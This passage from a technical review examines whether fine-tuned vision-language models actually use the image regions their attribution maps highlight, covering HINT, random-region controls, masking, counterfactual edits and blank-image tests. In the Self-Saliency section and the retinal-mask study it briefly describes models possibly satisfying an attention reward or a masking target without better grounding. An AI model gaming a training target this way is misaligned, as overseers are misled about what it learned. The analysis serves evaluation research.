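Blacking out the chosen region lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out another region of the same size, so the drop isn't just a response to any black box. But the list of 11 regions comes from ImaGenome, which probably helps MedFocus on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked areas are much smaller, MedFocus beat occlusion by only 1.3 points.

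Xiong and colleagues also applied their three conditions to Lingshu-7B, a medical model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Few questions met all three for either model, but the share was higher for Lingshu-7B (4.9%) than for the base model (2.3%). The test changes the image, so it is more direct evidence of reliance than a heatmap. Part of the difference may come from higher accuracy, because only correct answers can meet the conditions.

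### Testing words and image regions together

Deletion tests on the image alone can fail for vision-language models. If the model can guess the answer from the question alone, removing the relevant patches doesn't change its answer, and a good attribution map scores no better than a random one. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) ranked explanation methods by deleting and restoring image patches, then ranked them again by doing the same with words. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06.

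Their alternative measures how much the top-ranked patches $I_k$ and the top-ranked words $T_k$ matter in combination, where $k$ is the fraction removed:

$$\text{syn}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T) - f(I,\,T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T)$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 with everything present, 0.3 without the top patches, 0.3 without the top words and 0.2 without either. The synergy is 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.5. A matching formula starts from an empty input and adds the top patches and words. The final score averages the two results over all values of $k$. On 200 examples, its rank correlation with a much slower calculation of Shapley interactions was 0.92.

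Ky and colleagues tested eight methods on three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. Random maps scored 0.073. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, scored highest at 0.102. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, scored 0.101. Grad-CAM scored 0.084, and two methods designed for vision-language models, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, scored 0.081. These differences are small compared with the spread between questions, which was around 0.1 or more for every method, but AttnLRP and rollout did score statistically significantly higher than random maps.

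The measure rewards synergy, meaning how much the model depends on combining the image and the question, so a faithful map can score worse than an unfaithful one. If the model's confidence is 0.9 with the image, the question or both, and 0.1 with neither, a perfect map scores 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.8, while a map that highlights irrelevant tokens scores about 0. Ky and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing datasets designed to make guessing from text hard. It could still distort a before-and-after comparison, because fine-tuning can change synergy, and therefore the score, even if the maps are equally faithful.

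Attention rollout is near the top of this ranking but had the lowest overlap of all 11 existing methods on the chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did well on two of the X-ray datasets but only slightly better than random here. The two tests score different properties of a map. The X-ray test scores the area of a box, so broad, smooth maps like those of Grad-CAM do better than scattered ones. The synergy test uses only the order of the tokens, so a scattered map can do well if its top patches matter. It also scores the ranking of words, which the X-ray test does not.

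The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation is only likely until someone runs both tests on the same models. Rollout's high score is also a reason for caution, because its map, like other raw-attention maps, doesn't depend on the target score.

### Results that depend on the method or the test images

Switching between two closely related attribution methods can reverse a finding. In a 2026 chest X-ray experiment, three image classifiers all had an area under the curve above 99%, but which one had the most stable explanations depended on the variant of Grad-CAM used. LayerCAM ranked InceptionV3 highest, with a stability score of 0.777, while GradCAM++ ranked DenseNet201 highest and gave InceptionV3 a score 17.3% lower. A claim that fine-tuning made a model's explanations more stable could likewise hold under one method but not the other.

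A model's attributions can also change with the test images, even when its weights stay the same. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a classifier reported, they computed the enrichment of the chest area in the heatmap.

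For DenseNet-121, the overall median fell by only 0.010 at Stanford and 0.011 in Hanoi. But five of the six findings that could be compared at Stanford had significantly lower enrichment than at NIH, with a drop of 0.230 for an enlarged heart. In Hanoi, four of ten dropped. These changes didn't show in the overall median because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. For ViT-B/16, the overall median rose by 0.203 at Stanford. This is another reason to compare two models on the same inputs.

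Maps centred on the chest didn't reliably accompany correct predictions either. After Chapagai and colleagues controlled for the classifier's confidence, DenseNet-121's predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong on the NIH data but more often right on the Hanoi data. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector calibrated on NIH data never improved its area under the curve by more than 0.011. If these results carry over from classifiers to models that answer questions, a more plausible heatmap from a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that its answer is right.

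### What the random-weights check can establish

A common sanity check replaces some or all of a model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution map. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. Chapagai and colleagues note that some explanation methods fail this check.

Their own Grad-CAM maps, which added almost nothing to error detection, passed the randomisation test. After they randomised the final classification layer, the average rank correlation with the original maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16. Randomising the last block as well gave correlations of −0.006 and 0.154, respectively.

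For DenseNet-121, passing was close to inevitable. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of feature maps, averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$F = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, each cell of its map is proportional to $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$, so the map divides the score among the cells. Replacing the weights $w_k$ with random numbers will almost certainly scramble the map.

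The check therefore shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but not that the dependence is correct. A method that ranked every region in reverse order of importance would pass too. The check also tests a far larger change than fine-tuning usually makes. A map could change completely when the weights are randomised and still look the same for a model that reads the mug's colour and one that guesses it. Placebo fine-tuning is a closer control, because it changes the weights in much the same way as the real training.

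### Cues that are missing from the test image

An attribution map of a test image divides credit among the things in that image, so it can't highlight a shortcut cue that isn't there. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows, using sheep images with a red square in the bottom right corner. They left the test images unchanged. The fine-tuned classifier learned to use the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. The missing square was the more likely cause of one such mistake, but Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which might suggest that the classifier had relied on the animal's appearance and misclassified it.

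Integrated gradients with a black baseline would have a similar problem, because the red square is absent from both the baseline and the photograph. With the square added to the baseline, the method would assign importance to the corner of the photograph where the square is missing, but choosing that baseline requires already knowing about the square.

Bacha and George look for the cue in the training images instead. For a test image and a training image, they compute how each one's loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the model's weights $\theta$, and compare the two gradients:

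$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{test}),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{train})\big)$$

A high value of $S$ means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of the parts responsible for that image's influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

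They tested these maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by keeping only the top-ranked 20% of a training image's pixels and taking one more training step on it. This lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. In another experiment, they added a patch to some of the training images of dogs. As the fraction with the patch grew, the classifier mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the top-ranked pixels in the training images fell on the patch. The patch was visible in those test images, so the evidence that the maps can find a cue missing from the test image comes mainly from the sheep.

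If most red mugs in a fine-tuning set stood in a kitchen with blue tiles, the method Bacha and George tested could in principle pick out the tiles even when the test photograph shows an office desk. It requires the fine-tuning images and a gradient with respect to the model's weights for each one. Bacha and George tried it only on image classifiers much smaller than current vision-language models.

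## Does attention to the right region mean that the model uses it?

A model can attend to the mug and still answer "white". Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing" and found it in models from several developers.

### Right region, wrong answer

The questions come from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, patches that overlapped a box got more attention than other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right part of the picture but connected the brand name "Logitech" with the words "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text.

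Liu and colleagues measured how well a layer locates the evidence using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen other patch, so 50% is chance. They used about 100 annotated examples to pick the best tenth of each model's layers, then tested those layers on four sets of questions about text in photographs, documents, infographics and receipts. For the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, attention maps from the chosen layers scored between 79.1% and 85.2%, compared with 57.0% to 68.5% for an average over all layers. The measure uses only the ranking of patches, so a map can score well even when the evidence gets a small share of the attention.

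They then used the maps to alter the image. If $e$ is a pixel's smoothed attention, scaled from 0 to 1, its new brightness is

$$\hat{I} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

In the altered images, the most attended areas kept their original brightness and the least attended lost half of theirs. When the eight models answered again from these images, exact-match accuracy rose for every model, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points (5.67 on average). Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed accuracy by less than a point either way.

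For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, Liu and colleagues used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL, because extracting the models' own maps caused memory problems. The largest gain, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, may therefore come partly from using a stronger model's maps. But the four models that used their own maps still gained 5.5 points on average, so they had not made full use of regions they already attended to.

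The reason is less clear. Attending to a line of small print doesn't guarantee that a model can read it, and dimming the rest of a document also hides text that might distract the model. Highlighting a random region of the same size would have been a useful control.

The experiment involved no fine-tuning, but it suggests that comparing attention maps before and after fine-tuning could miss an improvement in grounding. If a base model already attends to the mug but still answers "white", fine-tuning could teach it to take the colour from the mug without changing where it attends.

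### Training a model to rely on marked regions

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to directly train a model to rely on the right image regions, using a method called HINT, which produced the skateboard heatmaps described earlier. They used maps from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. These maps covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

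The model receives an image as a set of object regions. HINT computes the importance $\alpha_r$ of each region $r$ by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. It then looks for pairs of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people. With $S$ as the set of those pairs, the training loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in S} \big|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\big| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

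The second term is the ordinary loss for answering correctly. Since $\alpha_r$ is a gradient, reducing the first term requires the gradient of a gradient, which adjusts every layer between the regions and the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues compared these gradient importances with attention weights by hiding regions one at a time and measuring the change in the score. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient importances but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

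Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73%, whereas training the attention weights had brought no gain. They concluded that the model was now right for the right reasons.

Two of their other results fit that conclusion less well. The rank correlation between the model's importances and the human maps rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, although HINT had trained the model to match such maps. And nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions:

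| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% |
| HINT | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% |
| Adversarial training, no regions | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% |

The adversarial method in the last row discourages a model from answering from the question alone but gives it no information about where to look in the image. The method did almost as well as HINT on yes/no questions, so a large gain on those questions doesn't require better grounding.

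### Irrelevant and random regions gave the same gain

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. It tested HINT and a related method, SCR, which penalises a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. One control reversed the human importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. Another used random scores, drawn either once or again in every epoch. The table gives average accuracy on the VQA-CP test set over five runs.

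| Regions the training rewarded | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. They were also at most 0.2 points, which would be too small to matter much even if they were significant.

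Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss stops the model from fitting its training data so closely. If most mugs in the training set are white and most in the test set are red, anything that weakens the tendency to answer "white" will raise test accuracy, whether or not the model looks at the mug. As this explanation predicts, training accuracy fell from 84.0% in the base model to between 69.6% and 75.9% with the extra loss, depending on the kind of regions used.

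They tested the explanation with a loss that uses no regions at all. It adds a second term that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one:

$$L = \text{BCE}\big(P, A\big) + \text{BCE}\big(P, \mathbf{0}\big)$$

Here $P$ holds the model's scores for all answers and $A$ holds the correct ones. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Applying the second term to a fixed 1% of the data gave 48.9% on the test set, about the same as HINT and SCR.

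On VQAv2, where the usual answers are similar in the training and test sets, HINT and SCR with relevant regions each lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small rise for HINT on that dataset. The results are compatible because Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training set, while the drop came from fine-tuning only on questions with human annotations.

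The human regions did affect the attributions. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the most influential region for a correct answer was not one of the three most relevant. This happened for 70.24% of correct answers with HINT and 80.22% with SCR, lower rates than when they trained with irrelevant or random regions. So training on relevant regions produced somewhat better attributions than training on random ones, but the same accuracy. Someone who saw only the improved heatmaps and the higher accuracy would probably have assumed that one had caused the other.

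### Objects missing from the model's input

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that these experiments did not test grounding fairly. The models receive the output of an object detector instead of the photograph, and the detector misses some objects and misidentifies others. If it mistakes a mug for a bowl, the training procedure still marks that region as relevant because it is in the right place, so the model learns to answer questions about mugs from a region described as a bowl.

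In GQA, a dataset that labels the objects needed to answer each question, the model's input contained all the necessary information for only 30% of the training questions. Reich and Schultz found an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question when they matched objects by position alone, but only 2.6 when they also required the right name and attributes.

To correct the training data, the researchers represented each object by its name, attributes and position, then fixed or added any information needed to answer a question. They didn't correct the test inputs, but they reported separate results for test questions whose inputs were already complete. The usual answers to the test questions differed from those to the training questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding each grounding method to the same model with the same inputs.

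| Method | Usual training, all questions | Usual training, complete questions | Corrected training, complete questions | Corrected training, complete questions, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +1.7 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | −0.7 | +3.6 | not tested |
| SCR | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | +1.6 | −2.2 |

The first three columns of results are for UpDn, the model used in the earlier studies, and the last is for LXMERT, a transformer. VisFIS combines several objectives, and attention alignment trains the attention weights directly. With corrected inputs, VisFIS improved accuracy a good deal, while HINT improved it only a little in one model and lowered it in the other. Even without a grounding method, correcting the inputs raised UpDn's accuracy on the complete questions from 55.9% to 62.5%.

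Reich and Schultz didn't repeat the random-region control, so their results don't refute the explanation that Shrestha and colleagues gave for the gains on VQA-CP. Reich and Schultz's closest comparison kept the corrected inputs but went back to marking relevant objects by position alone. With that change, UpDn's gain from VisFIS fell from 6.3 to 3.9 points, and its gain from attention alignment fell from 3.6 to 1.5. Pointing the model to the right objects therefore seems to matter for those two methods, at least when the input contains those objects.

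The benefit did not carry over to VQA-HAT, the dataset with the human maps that HINT was designed for. On its complete questions with unfamiliar answer patterns, VisFIS raised the proportion of well-grounded questions from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy rose only from 28.56% to 28.62%. Reich and Schultz suspect that the dataset is the reason, because its object labels cover only 80 categories and its questions often depend on common sense.

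They offer a more general explanation in a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024). A correct answer should require both grounding and correct reasoning about what the model has found:

$$\text{correct answer} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{grounding} \wedge \text{reasoning}$$

A model can therefore become better grounded without becoming more accurate, because its reasoning may still fail. In a test that ruled out shortcuts, no answer would be correct but badly grounded. On VQA-CP, UpDn gave correct but badly grounded answers to 36.2% of questions, and correct and well-grounded answers to only 14.2%. The other three tests examined had the same problem. Some of these answers may count as badly grounded only because the annotations missed an object, but that is unlikely to explain so many. Accuracy on VQA-CP is therefore a poor measure of grounding, which affects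 both the original claim for HINT and part of the argument against it.

### Rewarding attention to what the model describes

Self-Saliency, the method that Berger and colleagues introduced in October 2026, rewards a model for attending to the objects it mentions in its own reasoning. For a reasoning step whose objects cover the set of patches $u$, the reward is based on

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average attention on the patches in } u}{\text{highest attention on any patch in the image}}$$

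As noted earlier, attention in the two rewarded heads did not rise when the text was held fixed, and the model had mainly changed what it wrote. The formula can also reward the model for moving attention between patches outside the described region. Suppose the region gets an average attention of 0.02 and a patch in the corner gets 0.20, so $\phi$ is 0.1. If the corner's attention drops to 0.10 and the other 0.10 spreads along the edge of the picture, $\phi$ doubles even though attention to the region stays the same.

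Something like this may have happened. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the top left patch 6.64 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. After training, attention in the rewarded heads had moved away from the corners, mostly to the rest of the border, with a smaller share going to the centre. Berger and colleagues don't report $\phi$ itself on the fixed text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

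The experiments include controls like those the original work on HINT lacked. One version rewarded attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image, and another rewarded attention to objects named in the question. The scores are averages over 25 benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before further training | 61.1 |
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 62.7 |
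| Then reinforcement learning without an attention reward | 63.5 |
| Reward for attending to the centre | 63.4 |
| Reward for attending to objects in the question | 63.3 |
| Reward for attending to objects in the reasoning | 64.3 |

Only the last version improved on reinforcement learning alone, so the choice of regions seems to matter here. But the advantage is 0.8 points, and the published error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the training seed. Berger and colleagues also tried dividing by the average attention instead of the highest, which stops a model from earning the reward by lowering its peak attention. The score was then 63.2, and the advantage disappeared. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusions, the full method scored 55.7, compared with 57.1 without the attention reward and 63.2 for the original model.

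### When the attribution was the training target

If fine-tuning rewarded a model for high attribution on the mug, high attribution afterwards is weak evidence of grounding. It shows at most that the training met its target. HINT trains on gradients, which are a better target than attention weights, but Shrestha and colleagues found that most correct answers after HINT training still depended mainly on the wrong region.

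A shift in attribution is more informative about what the model uses if nobody trained for it, as with the shift Moeller and colleagues found in CLIP. After training with an attribution reward, the evidence has to come from a measure the reward did not include. Berger and colleagues averaged attention over every head in the same layer and found a small rise, but that average still includes the two rewarded heads and still measures only attention. Repainting the mug and recording the model's answer would be a more independent check. A control trained towards irrelevant regions, as in the work of Shrestha and colleagues, can separate the effect of the chosen regions from the effect of adding any extra loss.

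### Answers without the image

A model has an attention map even if its answer never depends on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays and found such a model. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient that had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite label. A model that reads the finding from the image should change its correct answers mainly when the label changes.

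| Model | Medical model | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | no | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | no | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | yes | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, without images | yes | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | yes | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | no | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

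The remaining two systems were another language model without images and a simple classifier that used only image features. MedGemma-27B scored higher than two models that received X-rays, although it received none. LLaVA-Med-7B always answered "yes", whichever X-ray it received. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its changes didn't follow the finding.

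Much of MedGemma-27B's success came from the choice of questions. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions asking whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, more than Gemma-4-26B. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on that subset. When Lotfinia and colleagues gave equal weight to X-rays with and without the finding, MedGemma-27B's accuracy was 49.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

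They also blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as evidence. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B. Blacking out an equally large region elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the first, changed 9.6% to 15.3%. Correct answers that stayed the same are not necessarily guesses, because the evidence may extend beyond the marked region. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. The models were no more confident when their answer depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% for those answers and 93.5% for correct answers that stayed the same.

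Lotfinia and colleagues did not fine-tune the language or vision-language models, and none had been trained on the test questions. The three medical models had earlier been trained on medical data, and the MedGemma models' data included X-rays and reports from the main source of the questions. The study did not test the versions from before that training, so it can't show whether the training made the models rely more or less on the image. Of the two medical models that received images, one used them and the other did not, so medical training alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the image.

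A model's written explanation can be as misleading as a heatmap. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, asked the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision whether a photograph supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They compared the model's explanations with human ones using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

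| Model and input | Accuracy | BERTScore of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, photographs | 41.3–44.5% | 0.866–0.869 |
| Original model, black images | 36.0–36.9% | 0.871 |
| Fine-tuned model, photographs | 83.3% | 0.892 |

The ranges cover two prompts that list the possible labels in different orders. A fluent description of visual evidence does not show that the model got it from the image. When given a black image and the sentence "the man is inside washing dishes", the original model described a person standing at a sink. Its explanations scored slightly higher with black images than with photographs, although its answers were close to chance.

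Pitta and colleagues suggest that these scores also cast doubt on whether the fine-tuned model uses the image. That doubt is reasonable for its explanations, whose BERTScore of 0.892 is only slightly above what the original model reached on black images. But they gave black images only to the original model, so the results don't show how the fine-tuned one would answer without the photographs. If its accuracy stayed near 83% on black images, it would have learned to judge the sentences by their wording. If its accuracy fell to chance, its answers would depend on the photographs, though not necessarily on the right part of them.

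## Which further tests support or overturn a claim of grounding?

Replacing a photograph with a black image can show whether a model relies on the photograph at all, but not which part of it matters. To find out, researchers can alter one piece of evidence at a time, in the photograph or the question, and compare how much the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models change.

### Masking the mug and an equal-sized control

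In one test, the researcher covers the mug with a grey rectangle and records how far the log-probability of "red" falls. The researcher picks the region in advance, unlike in a deletion test, so every model loses the same part of the picture. Covering an equally large area elsewhere, such as a patch of bare desk, controls for the general effect of the rectangle. The invented figures below are for a base model and two fine-tuned versions of it, A and B, which have identical heatmaps centred on the mug.

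| Loss in log-probability of "red" | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug covered | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Control area covered | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Model A's reliance on the mug rose by (1.8 − 0.4) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.3, while model B's did not change. Without the control, model A's rise would have been measured as 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, because fine-tuning also made it a little more sensitive to masks in general. The identical heatmaps are consistent with this result, since a model can attend to the mug without using it.

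Greater confidence can also inflate the result. If fine-tuning merely doubled every logit, the gap between the logits for "red" and "white" would double, and so would each mask's effect on that gap, but the ratio between the two effects would stay the same. In the example, masking the mug reduces the gap 4.5 times as much as the control mask does in model A and 1.5 times as much in the base model, so greater confidence is an unlikely explanation.

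Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, report a real pair of models that resembles this one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to answer questions about images of the retina, with the 32-billion-parameter version as its teacher. One copy learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities on the original images. Another also learned to lose confidence, as the teacher did, when a mask hid the region in question. For an image $x$, they measured the margin between the right answer $y^+$ and the most probable wrong one:

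$$m(x) = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \max_{y \neq y^+} \log p(y \mid x)$$

They then measured how much more the margin fell under a mask on the relevant region than under a random mask. The difference was 0.786 for the first copy and 2.023 for the second, although their accuracy on unaltered images differed by only 0.11 points. These figures cover only questions where the finding was present, because hiding an area without the finding need not lower the probability of "no".

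Lan and colleagues argue that two models can match in everything measured on the original image, including attention maps, and still respond differently when the evidence is removed. Their figures support this for accuracy, but both models are fine-tuned copies of the base model, so the figures don't show how far either moved from it. The second model's score also measures something close to what its training rewarded, so the model could have learned to lose confidence whenever a mask covered the region named in the question, without getting better at reading the retina. Realistic image edits that add or remove the finding would be a more independent test.

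A single control area may happen to cover something important. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses several control areas, each the same size as the evidence region. It replaces their image tokens with the average of neighbouring tokens instead of painting a rectangle on the picture.

Finding the relevant region can be a problem too. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) automates this step by extracting the main noun phrase from the question, giving it to an object detector and refining the resulting box into an outline. If the detector finds nothing, the procedure alters the whole image. This happened for fewer than 3% of questions on two benchmarks but for about 19% on HallusionBench, mostly with charts. Results for those questions measure reliance on the whole image, so a report should list them separately.

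A model may still use an object even if masking it lowers performance only slightly. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that hiding an object made models less likely to confirm that it was there, but the rest of the scene could still lead them to answer "yes". For instance, a coaster and a coffee machine might be enough to suggest a mug.

Few studies have run a removal test on a model both before and after fine-tuning. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2022) did so in *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* with VinVL, a captioning model that originally described objects. They fine-tuned it to describe settings, such as a house or a ski resort, then removed up to three of the objects most typical of each scene. This changed 41% of the original model's captions but only 13% of the fine-tuned model's.

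A caption that names a surfboard has to change when the surfboard disappears, but one that says only "at the sea" can stay the same, so this result doesn't establish that fine-tuning made the model rely less on those objects. Scoring the same fixed caption in both models would have avoided this problem.

### Editing the picture so that the correct answer changes

Masking can't show whether a model reads the mug's colour or only detects that a mug is there. Repainting the mug blue can, because the mug stays in place while the correct answer changes. For the original picture $x$ and the edited picture $x'$, the shift towards the new answer is

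$$M = \log\frac{p(\text{blue}\mid x')}{p(\text{red}\mid x')} - \log\frac{p(\text{blue}\mid x)}{p(\text{red}\mid x)}$$

If fine-tuning taught the model to read the mug's colour, $M$ should be larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. The fine-tuned model should also answer "blue" more often. This is a separate test, because a large shift may still leave "red" or "white" as its top answer.

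Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a familiar number, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, its answer stayed the same after the edit, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the number shown in the picture.

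Image editors can introduce errors. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) requires each edit to change one object or attribute, make a different answer option clearly true and the old answer clearly false, and avoid details too small to see. Its image editor completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, or 86.6%. The questions with completed edits may differ from the rest, so a comparison has to use the same successful edits for both models. The editor also returned every picture as a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel square, which could alter the shape or sharpness of parts it was supposed to leave alone.

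An edit that doesn't change the correct answer is a good control for such side effects. In the counting experiment described earlier, *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* included a version that recoloured an object in an irrelevant part of the picture, so the correct count stayed the same. For the mug question, the control could be a photograph with the lamp repainted blue. If that also moves the answer towards "blue", the model may be responding to the amount of blue in the picture. To select their chest X-ray cases, Xiong and colleagues used a similar pair of edits, one to the finding and one to everything else.

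*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead chooses what to edit from the model's written explanation. If the explanation cites a pedestrian on the curb, the editor changes the pedestrian. This is a sensible way to check an explanation, but a base model and its fine-tuned version may explain their answers differently. They would then be tested on different edits, so their results would not be directly comparable.

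### Swapping or blurring the whole image

When an edit isn't practical, researchers can replace the photograph with another one. This can show whether the answer follows the property in question, but not which region matters, because the whole picture changes. To score a model, Lotfinia and colleagues take the percentage of correct answers that change when an X-ray is replaced by one with the opposite label, and subtract the percentage that change when the replacement has the same label. Gemma-4-26B scored 30.9 points. A model that gives the same answer to every image scores zero.

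Even this score can partly reflect something other than the finding. The four systems that used the image scored 22.7 to 41.8 points, but 16.1 to 33.5 when Lotfinia and colleagues kept only cases in which all the X-rays had the same view of the chest. The systems may therefore have been responding partly to the view, although the smaller set of questions may also have differed in other ways.

Blank or irrelevant images are less informative because the result depends on the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with one photograph of a cat. When the three vision-language models that normally used the image answered a question about a finding, they now always said "no". They therefore lost all their correct "yes" answers but kept many of their correct "no" answers. Yet with the original X-rays, those "no" answers may have depended on the image as much as the "yes"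 answers did.

A similar problem affects the blurring test that Zhou and colleagues ran on 12 benchmarks. They blurred each picture in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared, and counted the answers that stayed the same throughout. On average, 32.2% of answers stayed the same for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. On RePOPE, a benchmark about whether objects are present in photographs, blurring lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct.

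Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks reward answers that don't respond to the lost detail. But a model that uses the detail in the sharp picture could produce the same pattern if it answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object. With heavy blur, it would answer "no" to everything. Only its original "no" answers would stay the same, and they would be about as accurate as before, while overall accuracy would fall to roughly half. Separate figures for "yes" and "no" answers would help distinguish this model from one that was guessing all along.

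The same caution applies to the measure in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), which subtracts a model's accuracy with shuffled images from its accuracy with real ones. Fine-tuning could change this difference by changing the default answer. The paper also counts questions that a model gets right only with the shuffled image, which could reveal cases where the real image misled the model.

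### Changing the question

If fine-tuning taught a model to use the question properly, its answer should change when the question requires different evidence and stay the same when only the wording differs. If "mug" is replaced with "lamp", the model should give the lamp's colour, but it should still answer "red" to "Which colour is the mug next to the laptop?" To test a claim about template words, researchers can delete or reword the template in both models. The difference between the logits for "red" and "white" is the safer target score for that test, as explained earlier.

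A model can give the same answer to reworded questions without using the image, for example by always answering "white". *PSF-Med* (2026) tested medical models and found that MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the image in 84% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of question. The paper suggests that the model's stability under rewording may come partly from relying on language alone. Rewording tests are therefore much more useful when the same questions are also tested with edited or swapped images.

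How much a model relies on the image versus the text also depends on the questions. *ModaLens* (2026) measured how often answers changed when it swapped only the question or only the image.

| Medical dataset | Cases | Question swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
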